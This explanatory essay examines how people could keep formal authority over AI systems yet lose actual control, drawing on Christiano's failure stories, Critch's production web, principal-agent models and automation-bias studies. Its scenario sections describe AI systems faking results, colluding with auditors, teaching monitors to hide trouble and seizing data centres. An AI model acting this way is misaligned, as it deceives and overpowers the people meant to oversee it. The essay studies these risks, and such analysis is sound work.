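# Losing actual control to AI while keeping formal control, and whether it leads to human extinction

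## What does it mean to keep formal control but lose actual control?

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that people could keep every legal right to direct AI systems but be unable to change what those systems do. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an imaginary maker of electric-car batteries that replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business-running software, because each replacement raises profits. Suppose this company still has a board of human directors, who can dismiss the software at any meeting by a simple majority. Nobody on the board knows the suppliers, because the software negotiated the contracts. It also rewrote the factory's control code, and the managers who used to do such work left years ago. If the directors dismissed the software, the factory would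 stop the next day and the company would be insolvent within a month, so each year they leave it in place.

Formal control is the recognised right to decide, which owners, boards, voters, officials and commanders hold. The directors have it, but they lack actual (or de facto) control, which is the practical ability to notice that a process is going wrong, agree to change it, and change it in time, with losses people can survive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can leave individual actions to machines and keep meaningful influence, provided they can still challenge decisions, alter the objectives and revise the whole arrangement. The directors lost actual control when they could no longer revise the arrangement, which may have been long after they stopped running the factory.

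Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come true without any action, such as the sun rising, don't count. Under this definition, commanding machines is only one way for people to get what they want. People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when fabricated evidence from AI tools overwhelms a court. Chin and colleagues also insist on always asking who is in control and at what level. For example, a company's board might lose control of purchasing but keep the power to decide the company's purpose.

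### Four abilities

People lose actual control, as defined above, when they lose any one of its four parts: noticing a problem, agreeing on a decision, carrying it out, and surviving its consequences.

A board that learns about its company only from reports written by software can still vote on anything, but it may not notice what matters. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells stories about networks of automated firms. In one, the directors cannot tell whether their firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it, so they do not know when to use their votes.

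People who know what is wrong may still fail to agree on a response. For example, the finance ministers of twelve countries might all see that automated lenders have stopped lending to small farms. Each minister would have the legal power to forbid this at home, but a country that acted alone would lose the lenders' money to its neighbours, so each would wait for the others.

Carrying out a decision takes people with the right skills. A parliament might vote unanimously to make its tax office go back to using human assessors. But by then, the last official who could assess a large company might have retired, and software might have rewritten the tax code at such length that no person has read it. The order would be lawful, but nobody could carry it out.

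The easiest part of actual control to overlook is whether people can switch a system off without doing themselves serious harm, because everything else can be in working order. A city may have a reliable off switch for the system that schedules its food deliveries, officials who see that the system is failing, and a council that agrees on what to do. But if the shops hold three days of food and a manual service would take three months to rebuild, pressing the switch could do more harm than the fault. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a much larger version in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other options, and the AI workers could also stop them from reversing course. Having no other options is the same problem the city has. The AI workers' ability to stop people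 is a further assumption, and people can lose actual control without it, since the battery company's directors are stuck even with software that would shut down the moment they told it to.

This four-part division is an aid to analysis, not an established measure. The parts overlap; for example, a tax office that has lost its experts will also notice less. The division resembles the control loop that Chin and colleagues take from engineering, in which a system repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides and intervenes. Cost has no exact counterpart in that loop, and the closest concept in their framework is "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Measuring these parts is harder still. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 (no meaningful influence) and 1 (strong influence), but warn that this scale is not calibrated.

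Humanity can have control in this sense without constantly using it. This answers an objection, which Chin and colleagues report from earlier writers, that humanity never had such control and so cannot lose it. Nobody steers the world economy, but in the spring of 2020 governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks of recognising a new pandemic, paid many people to stay at home, and later reopened them. They often did this clumsily and at enormous expense, but they were able to do it and their societies survived, whereas the battery company's directors could not do the same with their company.

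### Titles without power

Many people in history have held the title of ruler while others governed. For most of the time between 1192 and 1868, Japan had an emperor in Kyoto, who held the highest rank in the country, and a shogun, a military ruler who held power or shared it with other warriors. The emperor formally appointed the shogun but could seldom refuse, because the shogun's side had the warriors and most of the revenue. In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba saw the problem and moved against the military government, but he lacked the means to defeat it. Its army took Kyoto, and he spent the rest of his life in exile.

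The comparison with AI fails in an important way. Shoguns needed farmers to grow rice and samurai to fight, so people always held power, and it could shift again. In 1868, domains with their own armies overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. A title that has lost its power can regain it when another armed group sees a reason to rally behind it. If machines did most of the producing and fighting, there might be no group of people able to do this.

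Shareholders in large companies are a milder case. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described American corporations whose shares were spread among so many small owners that the managers in effect chose themselves. Somebody who owns a hundred-thousandth of a company has a vote but little reason to study the accounts, and finding and persuading the other owners would cost more than it could return. The owners therefore lack the ability to agree. But an investor can buy up the shares, sack the managers and hire others. Managers also want salaries and fear prison. The battery company's directors could replace their software only with another program of the same kind, which would leave them just as dependent.

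### Power over others and power to achieve things

In both historical cases, one group of people had power over another. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes this from power to achieve things. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do, while power to achieve things is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. Illegitimate power over others always comes at somebody's expense, but power to achieve things doesn't have to. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer may become rich, and the patients gain capacities as well.

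Bales uses the distinction between power to achieve things and power over people to show that people would not necessarily become powerless if AI systems became very powerful. Such systems would have great power to achieve things, which does not by itself imply power over people. An argument that people would become powerless needs further steps, for instance that the systems would use up resources people need.

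Bales then names three conditions that "disempowerment" might refer to. Domination is AI systems holding illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is people losing the capacity to build decent lives, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, and mentions only in passing that widespread use of AI could make the world too complex for people to shape. But his terms also fit cases where no AI seizes power. The battery company's directors are disenfranchised within their own company, even though nobody orders them about and they may be wealthy and able to enjoy life.

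Whether disenfranchisement leads to extinction depends largely on whether it turns into incapacitation, which the definitions don't guarantee. Bales gives one reason to expect a connection. People who care whether humanity continues currently make many of the decisions that affect its survival, and disenfranchisement removes that safeguard. This argument rests on his working assumption that the AI systems in charge have no concern for human flourishing, and the connection is weaker without it. Bales also describes a case in which humanity is disenfranchised and does well. AI systems build a civilisation across the galaxy, in which people have no say, while people run a flourishing Earth.

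### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

Discussions of AI risk often conflate three outcomes that need separate arguments. AI takeover is an event in which one or more AI systems deliberately seize power against human wishes. Permanent disempowerment is a condition in which people have lost meaningful influence over their civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Systems that had seized power might keep people alive, people might permanently lose their influence without any system seizing it, and an asteroid could kill everyone without AI being involved.

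*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises a related distinction from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI. In active loss of control, which includes takeover, AI systems get round or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, as in the battery company example, people hand over important decisions because of competition or because they trust the systems, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for oversight to be practical.

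Philosophers use the term existential catastrophe for human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. By this definition, a healthy, well-fed humanity with no say in its future might already have suffered an existential catastrophe. Whether it has depends partly on how much we value having that say.

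Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why people could never regain control, since a society that has not recovered by some date may recover later. They also expect anyone who predicts extinction to explain how everyone dies. People are scattered widely and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a disaster that killed billions could still leave survivors.

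They also set out how the probabilities fit together. Let *E* be an existential catastrophe and *C* a civilisation-scale disaster that AI helps to cause. Then

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*).

An estimate that considers only disasters implicitly assigns zero probability to a gradual loss of control that happens without one. The probability of extinction through lost control is a separate calculation. It is the chance that people lose actual control, multiplied by the chance that they die out as a result if they do. With invented numbers, someone who puts the loss of control at 50% and extinction given that loss at 2% arrives at 1%. Two people who agree on the first probability can still differ a hundredfold on extinction because they disagree about the second.

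Takeover stories usually involve AI systems that lack intent alignment. A system is intent-aligned when it is trying to do what the person or body it serves wants. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes, such as booking the cheapest flight because it wrongly believes its user cares most about price. Intent alignment is also different from actual control, which depends on what people are able to do about the system. A firm may have actual control over a program that isn't intent-aligned, because any technician can unplug it, while the battery company may lack actual control over an intent-aligned program because it cannot do without it.

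Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the fear of machines in charge back through Alan Turing to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. The idea that people could lose control without anything seizing power developed more recently. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a slow ending in which more efficient competitors crowd out whatever people value, and he distinguished a shrinking share of resources from outright disappearance. Alexander described his automated economy in 2016. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, sketched a slow catastrophe that results from pursuing what people can measure, and in 2021 Critch added the "production web", a network of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from people. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, argued that even extinction need not come from a single misaligned system. In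 2024 Kasirzadeh contrasted "accumulative" with "decisive" risks, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument from the economy to culture and the state.

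## How can people approve every decision and still not be deciding?

The battery company's directors know that they are stuck. Other people could lose actual control without noticing, because they would still sign every decision and receive good reports. This can happen when people know too little about proposals to refuse them, or when they judge a system by measurements that no longer track what they care about.

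### Approval without knowledge

Economists have studied uninformed approval in human organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority is narrower than actual control because it does not include whether anyone could survive a change of course.

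Their model has a principal, such as a board of directors, and an agent, such as a manager. Together they can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one would do serious damage. The best project for the principal would earn her a profit of *B*. The agent has a favourite of his own, perhaps because it would help his career. If they carry out the agent's favourite, the principal earns α*B* on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests coincide. By investigating, the principal has a probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has a probability *e*. (This *E* is unrelated to the existential catastrophe in the earlier formula.)

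The principal has the last word. If her investigation succeeds, she chooses her own favourite and earns *B*. If it fails but the agent's succeeds, he recommends his favourite and she accepts, because refusing would earn her nothing and choosing blindly might land her with the damaging project. If both investigations fail, they do nothing. Her expected gain, before she subtracts the cost of investigating, is therefore

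*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *B* is 100 and the agent is very capable, with *e* at 0.95. If α is 0.9, a principal with an even chance of informing herself expects about 93. If her chance drops to 2%, she still expects about 86, because the agent wants nearly the same things as she does. But if α is 0.3, the same drop takes her from about 64 to about 30. She has the same right to overrule the agent in all four cases. As *E* falls towards zero, the formula shrinks to *e*α*B*. With a capable agent, the share of *B* she expects then depends almost entirely on α, which she can't influence in the model.

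The model also explains why a sensible principal would let *E* fall. She keeps investigating until a little more knowledge is no longer worth the effort, which happens when

(1 − α*e*)·*B* = *g*′(*E*),

where *g*′(*E*) is the extra effort it takes to raise *E* slightly. The left-hand side is the value of knowing for herself instead of relying on the agent. With α at 0.9, that value is 55 if the agent succeeds half the time, and 14.5 if he succeeds 95% of the time. So people will check a more capable agent less, even if its interests are no closer to theirs. This is reasonable as long as they are right about α. A principal who believed that α was 0.9 when it was really 0.3 would put in the effort suited to a value of 14.5, when knowing was actually worth 71.5. And because she checked so little, she would be slow to discover her mistake.

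Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that lower *E* further. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each. When a decision is urgent, every day of investigation costs money, so she investigates briefly or not at all. If many co-owners share the profit, each may leave the checking to the others. A company with scattered shareholders that receives thousands of proposals an hour from an AI system would meet all of these conditions.

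A boss may also gain by checking less often, because in the model an agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole conclude that firms do best when bosses are somewhat overloaded. I doubt this carries over to AI, since rejecting a program's work need not reduce its effort. But firms would have other reasons to cut reviews, such as speed, cost and competitors who have already cut theirs.

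A veto can be useful even when the principal is uninformed. In the basic model it is useless, because the agent's preferred project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. But Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the plausible projects would cause her a loss, she can refuse to sign until the agent proves that he isn't proposing that one. For example, a hospital manager who knows no chemistry can refuse to buy a drug without trial results. This only works with what economists call hard information, meaning evidence that the principal can verify. If she can assess neither the proposal nor the evidence for it, she has formal control but no actual control.

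### Reviewing two million decisions a day

In another example with invented numbers, a benefits agency's AI system makes 2 million decisions a day about who receives which payments. The agency has 400 reviewers, who each spend four minutes on a case and work eight hours a day, so each can review 120 cases a day. Together they can review 48,000 decisions, or 2.4% of the total. Reviewing every decision would take almost 16,700 reviewers.

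People can have actual control over a policy while reading very few of the decisions made under it, and 2.4% could be plenty. If 1% of decisions are wrong and the reviewers choose cases at random, they will come across about 480 of the day's 20,000 errors. This stops very few errors, but it gives the agency an accurate estimate of its error rate. If the rate doubled overnight, the staff could know by evening. Tax authorities similarly audit a small share of returns.

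Random checks are much worse at finding rare disasters. If one decision in 10 million does enormous harm, the agency makes such a decision every five days, and its reviewers see one about every seven months. A second program could pick out suspicious cases, but then the reviewers would mostly see the kinds of trouble that program can detect.

Random checks also can't reveal errors that reviewers fail to recognise. If 1% of decisions are wrong and reviewers miss half of the wrong ones they check, they will report an error rate of 0.5%. Hiring more reviewers who miss the same kinds of error won't correct that figure.

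### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Trained professionals show it even when using the tool is optional. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. The gap was probably larger on the three cases with planted errors, since the other three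 had none.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

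The general public also follows wrong advice from AI. For *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors.

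In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi asked people about visual details in films and deliberately used a model that usually got the answers wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that the share of people willing to admit they didn't know fell from 44% to 3% when AI was available. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

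Other studies suggest that people can be too suspicious of machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested samples from the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. In the trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. They usually caught such errors when they supervised the system, and the combination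 led to fewer errors overall.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because how carefully people check depends on what is at stake and how much effort checking takes, much as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback, participants rejected 42% of faulty advice, up from 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. Professionals doing their own jobs have more at stake and can recognize a wrong answer.

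*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommendations made people demand less evidence before saying yes. The effect was as large for experts as for novices, even though experts were better at telling good cases from bad ones.

Better tools can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers again planted errors in three of six recommendations, this time for 72 physicians. Physicians who also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the physicians reviewed the recommendations better by relying on more AI.

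These experiments could make people look either better or worse at reviewing than they would be in an automated economy. The researchers planted errors in a third or a half of the cases, and a reviewer who meets one error in ten thousand cases has far less reason to stay alert. But *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) points out that deferring to a system that is nearly always right is usually sensible. A more important limit is that somebody in the experiments always knew the right answer, while a board that reviews plans from software much more capable than its members may have nobody who knows it.

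### Judging by results

People who can't assess a decision can still assess its results. A patient doesn't need to understand surgery to notice that her knee has stopped hurting. The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how this check could fail.

Trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep whichever works best. But trial and error won't help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the attempts. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between progress on measurable goals and on other goals, since it can test enormous numbers of strategies against a measurable target. He contrasts several such targets with what people actually want: fewer reported crimes with less crime, higher reported life satisfaction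 with a good life, and wealth on paper with effective control over resources.

The last pair is closest to the subject of formal and actual control. Suppose an investor owns a large share of several automated companies and wants to use the profits to clean up a river. She instructs her advisers, money leaves her account, and she receives photographs, water readings and a letter of thanks from the mayor. If she has no other way to find out about the river, advisers who only produce convincing evidence will satisfy her as well as advisers who clean it. If the evidence costs less than the cleanup, the advisers who only produce evidence will also have better figures to show her. In Christiano's scenario, investors own ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into believing that they have had an impact. Similarly, police forces create a false sense of security and suppress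 complaints, and legislators pass laws that are good at seeming to solve problems.

This can happen without anyone plotting it, because institutions keep the methods that score well, and past a certain level of skill, faking success scores better than achieving it. Christiano thinks people will cope for a while by noticing bad measures and improving them. Eventually, though, the repairs will become too complicated for human reasoning, and people will hand them to systems that also learn by trial and error and need a measurable target. There may never be a moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong, since people really do get richer for a time, and educated people disagree in good faith about whether the situation is bad.

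The second part of the essay describes a cruder loss of control, in which some AI systems have come to seek influence for themselves. Military leaders might one day issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. Unlike the investor, who can't notice the failure, they would notice it at once. They would panic and try to respond, but they could do nothing because their response would have to go through the same systems.

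The first part of Christiano's essay doesn't end in extinction. Humanity spreads through the stars, but its present values have only a minor influence on what happens there. One comment on the essay warns that this can sound too peaceful, because if nearly all effective armies are robotic by then, systems with bad goals would end up controlling military force that humanity could not resist even if united.

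### A society that keeps repairing its measures

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is set in a world where people handle the spread of AI competently. ("Outer" alignment means that developers have trained a system towards the right goal.) Machine learning systems run factories, design robots, manage investments and choose weapons. People soon can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge by results: shareholders get their money, customers like the products, and American cities survive in war games.

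Some of the early results are fake. A financial adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that everything there appears to be fine. People fix these faults by penalising systems for gains that later prove fraudulent, checking the city by satellite, and auditing the auditors. When drones that nobody can trace to an owner threaten to steal and kidnap, people bring in new rules and many cameras, which succeed in making somebody answerable for every attack, although nobody understands how the rules work.

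Meanwhile, the world grows more complicated. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and chief executives need talking points from AI assistants to discuss their own companies. People are healthier and happier by every measure they have. They could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

The last safeguards to fail are the AI systems that people have trained to warn them of danger. At first, some of the warnings come with explanations that people can understand and act on. Later, nobody can tell real warnings from false ones. Ordinary auditors find no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always find one but can't demonstrate it in terms a person would understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart can't tell whether it makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system, which has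 learned to make sure that nobody ever reports trouble.

In Christiano's scenario, machines eventually disable the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the incoming data with data that always looks good. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano leaves open whether the rest of humanity is dead or only powerless.

He doesn't offer this story as his forecast. The alignment problem is harder in the story than he expects, society is more competent and the outcome is worse. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. It also assumes that the world goes from slightly strange to unrecognisable in about three years. He writes that a much slower change would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. He also suspects that a real society would be less united and might fall apart much earlier, amid fraud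 and theft by AI systems that nobody had managed to correct.

### Wouldn't people notice?

In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to plan his diet, and told his wife he would eat whatever it recommended. When it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, he struck vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. Some critics of Christiano's first part think people usually treat a new tool this way, applying it too widely, noticing where it gives silly answers, and then no longer using it there.

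Dantzig's example is a good objection to the idea that people will follow a bad measure into disaster. But he could read the menu before he ate anything, and he already knew what a meal looked like. A system that runs a company acts before anybody has inspected each step, and its mistakes may be much harder to spot than 500 gallons of vinegar. Christiano also agrees that people will repair bad measures for a while, but he claims they eventually fall behind. The dispute is therefore about how fast the world changes compared with how fast people learn, which Dantzig's example can't settle.

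Another objection is that institutions already have this problem. Companies lobby against the public interest and officials manipulate their statistics, yet societies get by. Christiano agrees that the problems are similar, at least in the short term. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, replies that people can usually see enough of how human institutions work to catch those who tamper with the figures, as eventually happened with CompStat, the New York police department's system for tracking crime. Machine learning systems may be harder to inspect.

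The AI researcher Rohin Shah disputed this in a comment on Clarke's essay, because researchers can study a machine learning system far more closely than a human brain. Another commenter replied that it is easier to find out why an editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post, because one can question the editor. Shah and Clarke then largely agreed that an institution that replaces its staff with AI systems one at a time might stay about as open to inspection as it is now, while one that AI systems have completely redesigned might not. Shah expects the chance to prevent the failure to come during the gradual stage, which is a reason for optimism, though he called his argument for continued openness "not particularly strong".

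Shah also questioned whether an imperfect measure is worse than the alternative, since people might prefer a biased policing algorithm with less crime to biased police officers with more crime. Clarke granted this, but added that each such choice can entrench the algorithm and set a precedent for using more capable systems, whose errors would do more harm.

Real gains can hide a loss of control for a long time. Clarke's example is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Trade with the British made the Māori better off at first, so it was far from obvious that they were losing control of their future. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. The Māori could see the confiscations when they came, but by then they were less able to resist.

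The same applies to any account of how favourable reports could lead to extinction. Hungry people know they are hungry, so false figures could hardly hide a slow famine from its victims. But the figures could hide the fact that people were losing the means to respond to a famine. In Christiano's 2021 story, this loss leads to mass death only because the machines then seize the data centres and kill those who resist, which turns it into a story about AI takeover.

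## Why might nobody stop the process while it could still be stopped?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives several versions of Critch's "production web" story, in which humanity goes extinct although no AI system ever seizes power. Some people in the story become worried while they can still vote, hold shares and go to court, yet nobody stops the process.

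### The production web

In the story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and competing technology companies turn it into management software. The software analyzes a company's cash flows, messages and office politics, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff and settle some of their quarrels. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

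Automated companies make deals faster than companies run by people. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. One company produces engineering software that can improve the management software. These companies now form a network that can run without input from companies outside it, and within a few years most of them have retired their human workers on generous terms.

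At this stage people have little to complain about, because the companies sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. Critch loosely describes each company's goal as maximising production in its industry, but its real objectives are encoded in a huge set of numbers that developers tuned during the early software boom and that nobody can interpret. Because banks with human managers are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail.

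The courts are little help. American competition law relies on the consumer welfare standard, under which courts consider whether a company's conduct hurts consumers, for instance through higher prices. A prosecutor would have to argue that the companies are harming customers who pay less every year. There is also no obvious defendant. Critch and Russell use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for harm from technology that has many creators, none uniquely accountable.

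This step is weaker than the others, because governments have other laws besides competition law. A water authority can forbid a company to drain a river however cheap its products are, and parliaments can pass new statutes. The story therefore works only if regulators fail too. In the version Critch labels 1c, governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries require less reporting, attract the companies and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance.

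Some people eventually ask their governments to shut the web down and return to an economy run by people. The governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive, which makes a shutdown harder than if machines were the only opponents. If 60% of a country's people got their food and medicine from the web, a shutdown would put their lives at risk to prevent a danger they had not yet felt, and many would probably side with the companies. In the story, no shutdown happens, and the companies have less and less need to please people and eventually use up resources that people need to live.

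### Different actors, same result

Versions 1a, 1b and 1c all end in the same way but differ in how they get there. In 1a, management software comes before engineering software. In 1b, coding assistants replace the engineers first, and one company then uses the technology to build automated managers. The companies abandon the banks in 1a, whereas in 1c some banks automate themselves and keep the business.

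Critch calls a process like this a robust agent-agnostic process, and his example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Somebody who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend to leave. Critch suspects that, similarly, shutting down or correcting one AI system or company would not be enough, and could even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete.

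He explains the robustness by comparing competition to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course. For example, if somebody opens a window in a room with a thermostat, the room cools and the heating comes on. Suppose ten haulage companies use software to dispatch their lorries, and one goes back to human dispatchers. Its prices rise, its customers move to the other nine, and when it fails they buy its lorries. The share of freight that software dispatches dips and then recovers, though nobody set out to restore it. If all ten went back to human dispatchers, an eleventh company could enter the market with software.

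Not every such process is harmful. Critch welcomes a proposal to have companies compete to supply AI regulation, which he thinks could help the rules keep pace with the technology.

His three versions illustrate robustness but can't establish it, because he wrote all the endings himself and kept competition strong in each. The argument depends on whether real competition is that strong and whether competitors could agree to weaken it.

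### The board that drops its check-ins

In a discussion of the story, Critch gave a smaller example. A board of directors has an automated chief executive that follows instructions well, and the board meets with it regularly to correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to make more and more decisions without checking in. The software may warn the directors that its decisions will drift from what they want, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it.

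A small game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Ten companies each earn 100 a year while all their boards keep the check-ins. A board that drops them gains 8 from faster deals. But its unsupervised software also makes mistakes that spread through shared suppliers and customers, which costs each of the ten companies 1.5, or 15 in total. One board's yearly earnings are then:

| | The other nine keep check-ins | The other nine drop them |
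|---|---|---|
| This board keeps check-ins | 100 | 86.5 |
| This board drops them | 106.5 | 93 |

The board earns 6.5 more by dropping its check-ins, whatever the others do. All ten therefore drop them and earn 93 each, although each would earn 100 if they all kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the directors can't escape it just by understanding it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) find the same structure in a model of layoffs, *The AI Layoff Trap*. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, *s*. The worker then spends less, which costs the industry ℓ in sales, and that loss falls equally on all *N* companies. If every task is equally easy to automate, a company gains from automating whenever

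*s* > ℓ/*N*,

while the companies as a group gain only if *s* > ℓ. In the check-in game, *s* is 8, ℓ is 15 and *N* is 10, so each board compares 8 with 1.5 when the group's interest is to compare 8 with 15.

A few large companies or countries can hold back where many small ones can't, because each bears a larger share of the harm it causes. A single owner of all ten companies would bear the whole loss of 15, and so would keep the check-ins. If dropping the check-ins gained a company only 5, two competitors would also keep them, because each would bear 7.5 of the harm. Ten competitors would still drop them, because each would bear only 1.5.

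Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that non-binding agreements fail, because each company still gains by breaking its promise, but that a tax on automation can succeed. In the check-in game, any charge above 6.5 on companies that drop their check-ins would make all ten keep them. Such a charge requires a government that can see what boards do and won't lose its companies to a more lenient neighbour. A competition authority could also see a private agreement to work more slowly as a cartel. The layoff model is about lost sales rather than lost control, and the trap it describes disappears if displaced workers find equally well-paid work.

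Boards also face the same rivals year after year, which makes cooperation easier than the table suggests. Hila (2026) recalls in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that tit-for-tat was the successful strategy in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If the nine other boards answered a defection by dropping their own check-ins a year later, the defector would gain 6.5 once and then lose 7 every year. But if they took five years to notice, the defector would already have gained 32.5, and cancelling that out would take almost five years of retaliation. They might well be slow to notice, since a board can hold every meeting while approving everything the software proposes.

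Dropping check-ins also becomes more tempting as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which check-ins take 10. Dropping them makes the project about 1.1 times as fast. Once software does the other 90 hours of work in one hour, the project takes 11 hours, and dropping the same check-ins makes it 11 times as fast. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. In the game, the gain might therefore start at 1, when every board would keep its check-ins, and later rise past 1.5.

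*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the same pressure inside AI companies. It cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. People at these companies still set the overall direction of research and make major release decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues expect the companies to start delegating these too. The problem extends beyond supervising software. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, links competitive pressure to shorter timelines for governance.

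### Why stopping gets harder

A board that drops its check-ins this year could restore them next year, though it would lose some speed. Restoring them after twenty years would be much harder, partly because the people who knew how to question the software would have left.

Organisations can lose skills they once had. In the 1980s the United States made a classified material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, and then stopped. When it needed more, it had few records of the process and almost none of the staff who had known it, and relearning the process took years. It succeeded because it still had laboratories, money and other scientists. A society that had also automated its laboratories would find it harder to recover a lost skill.

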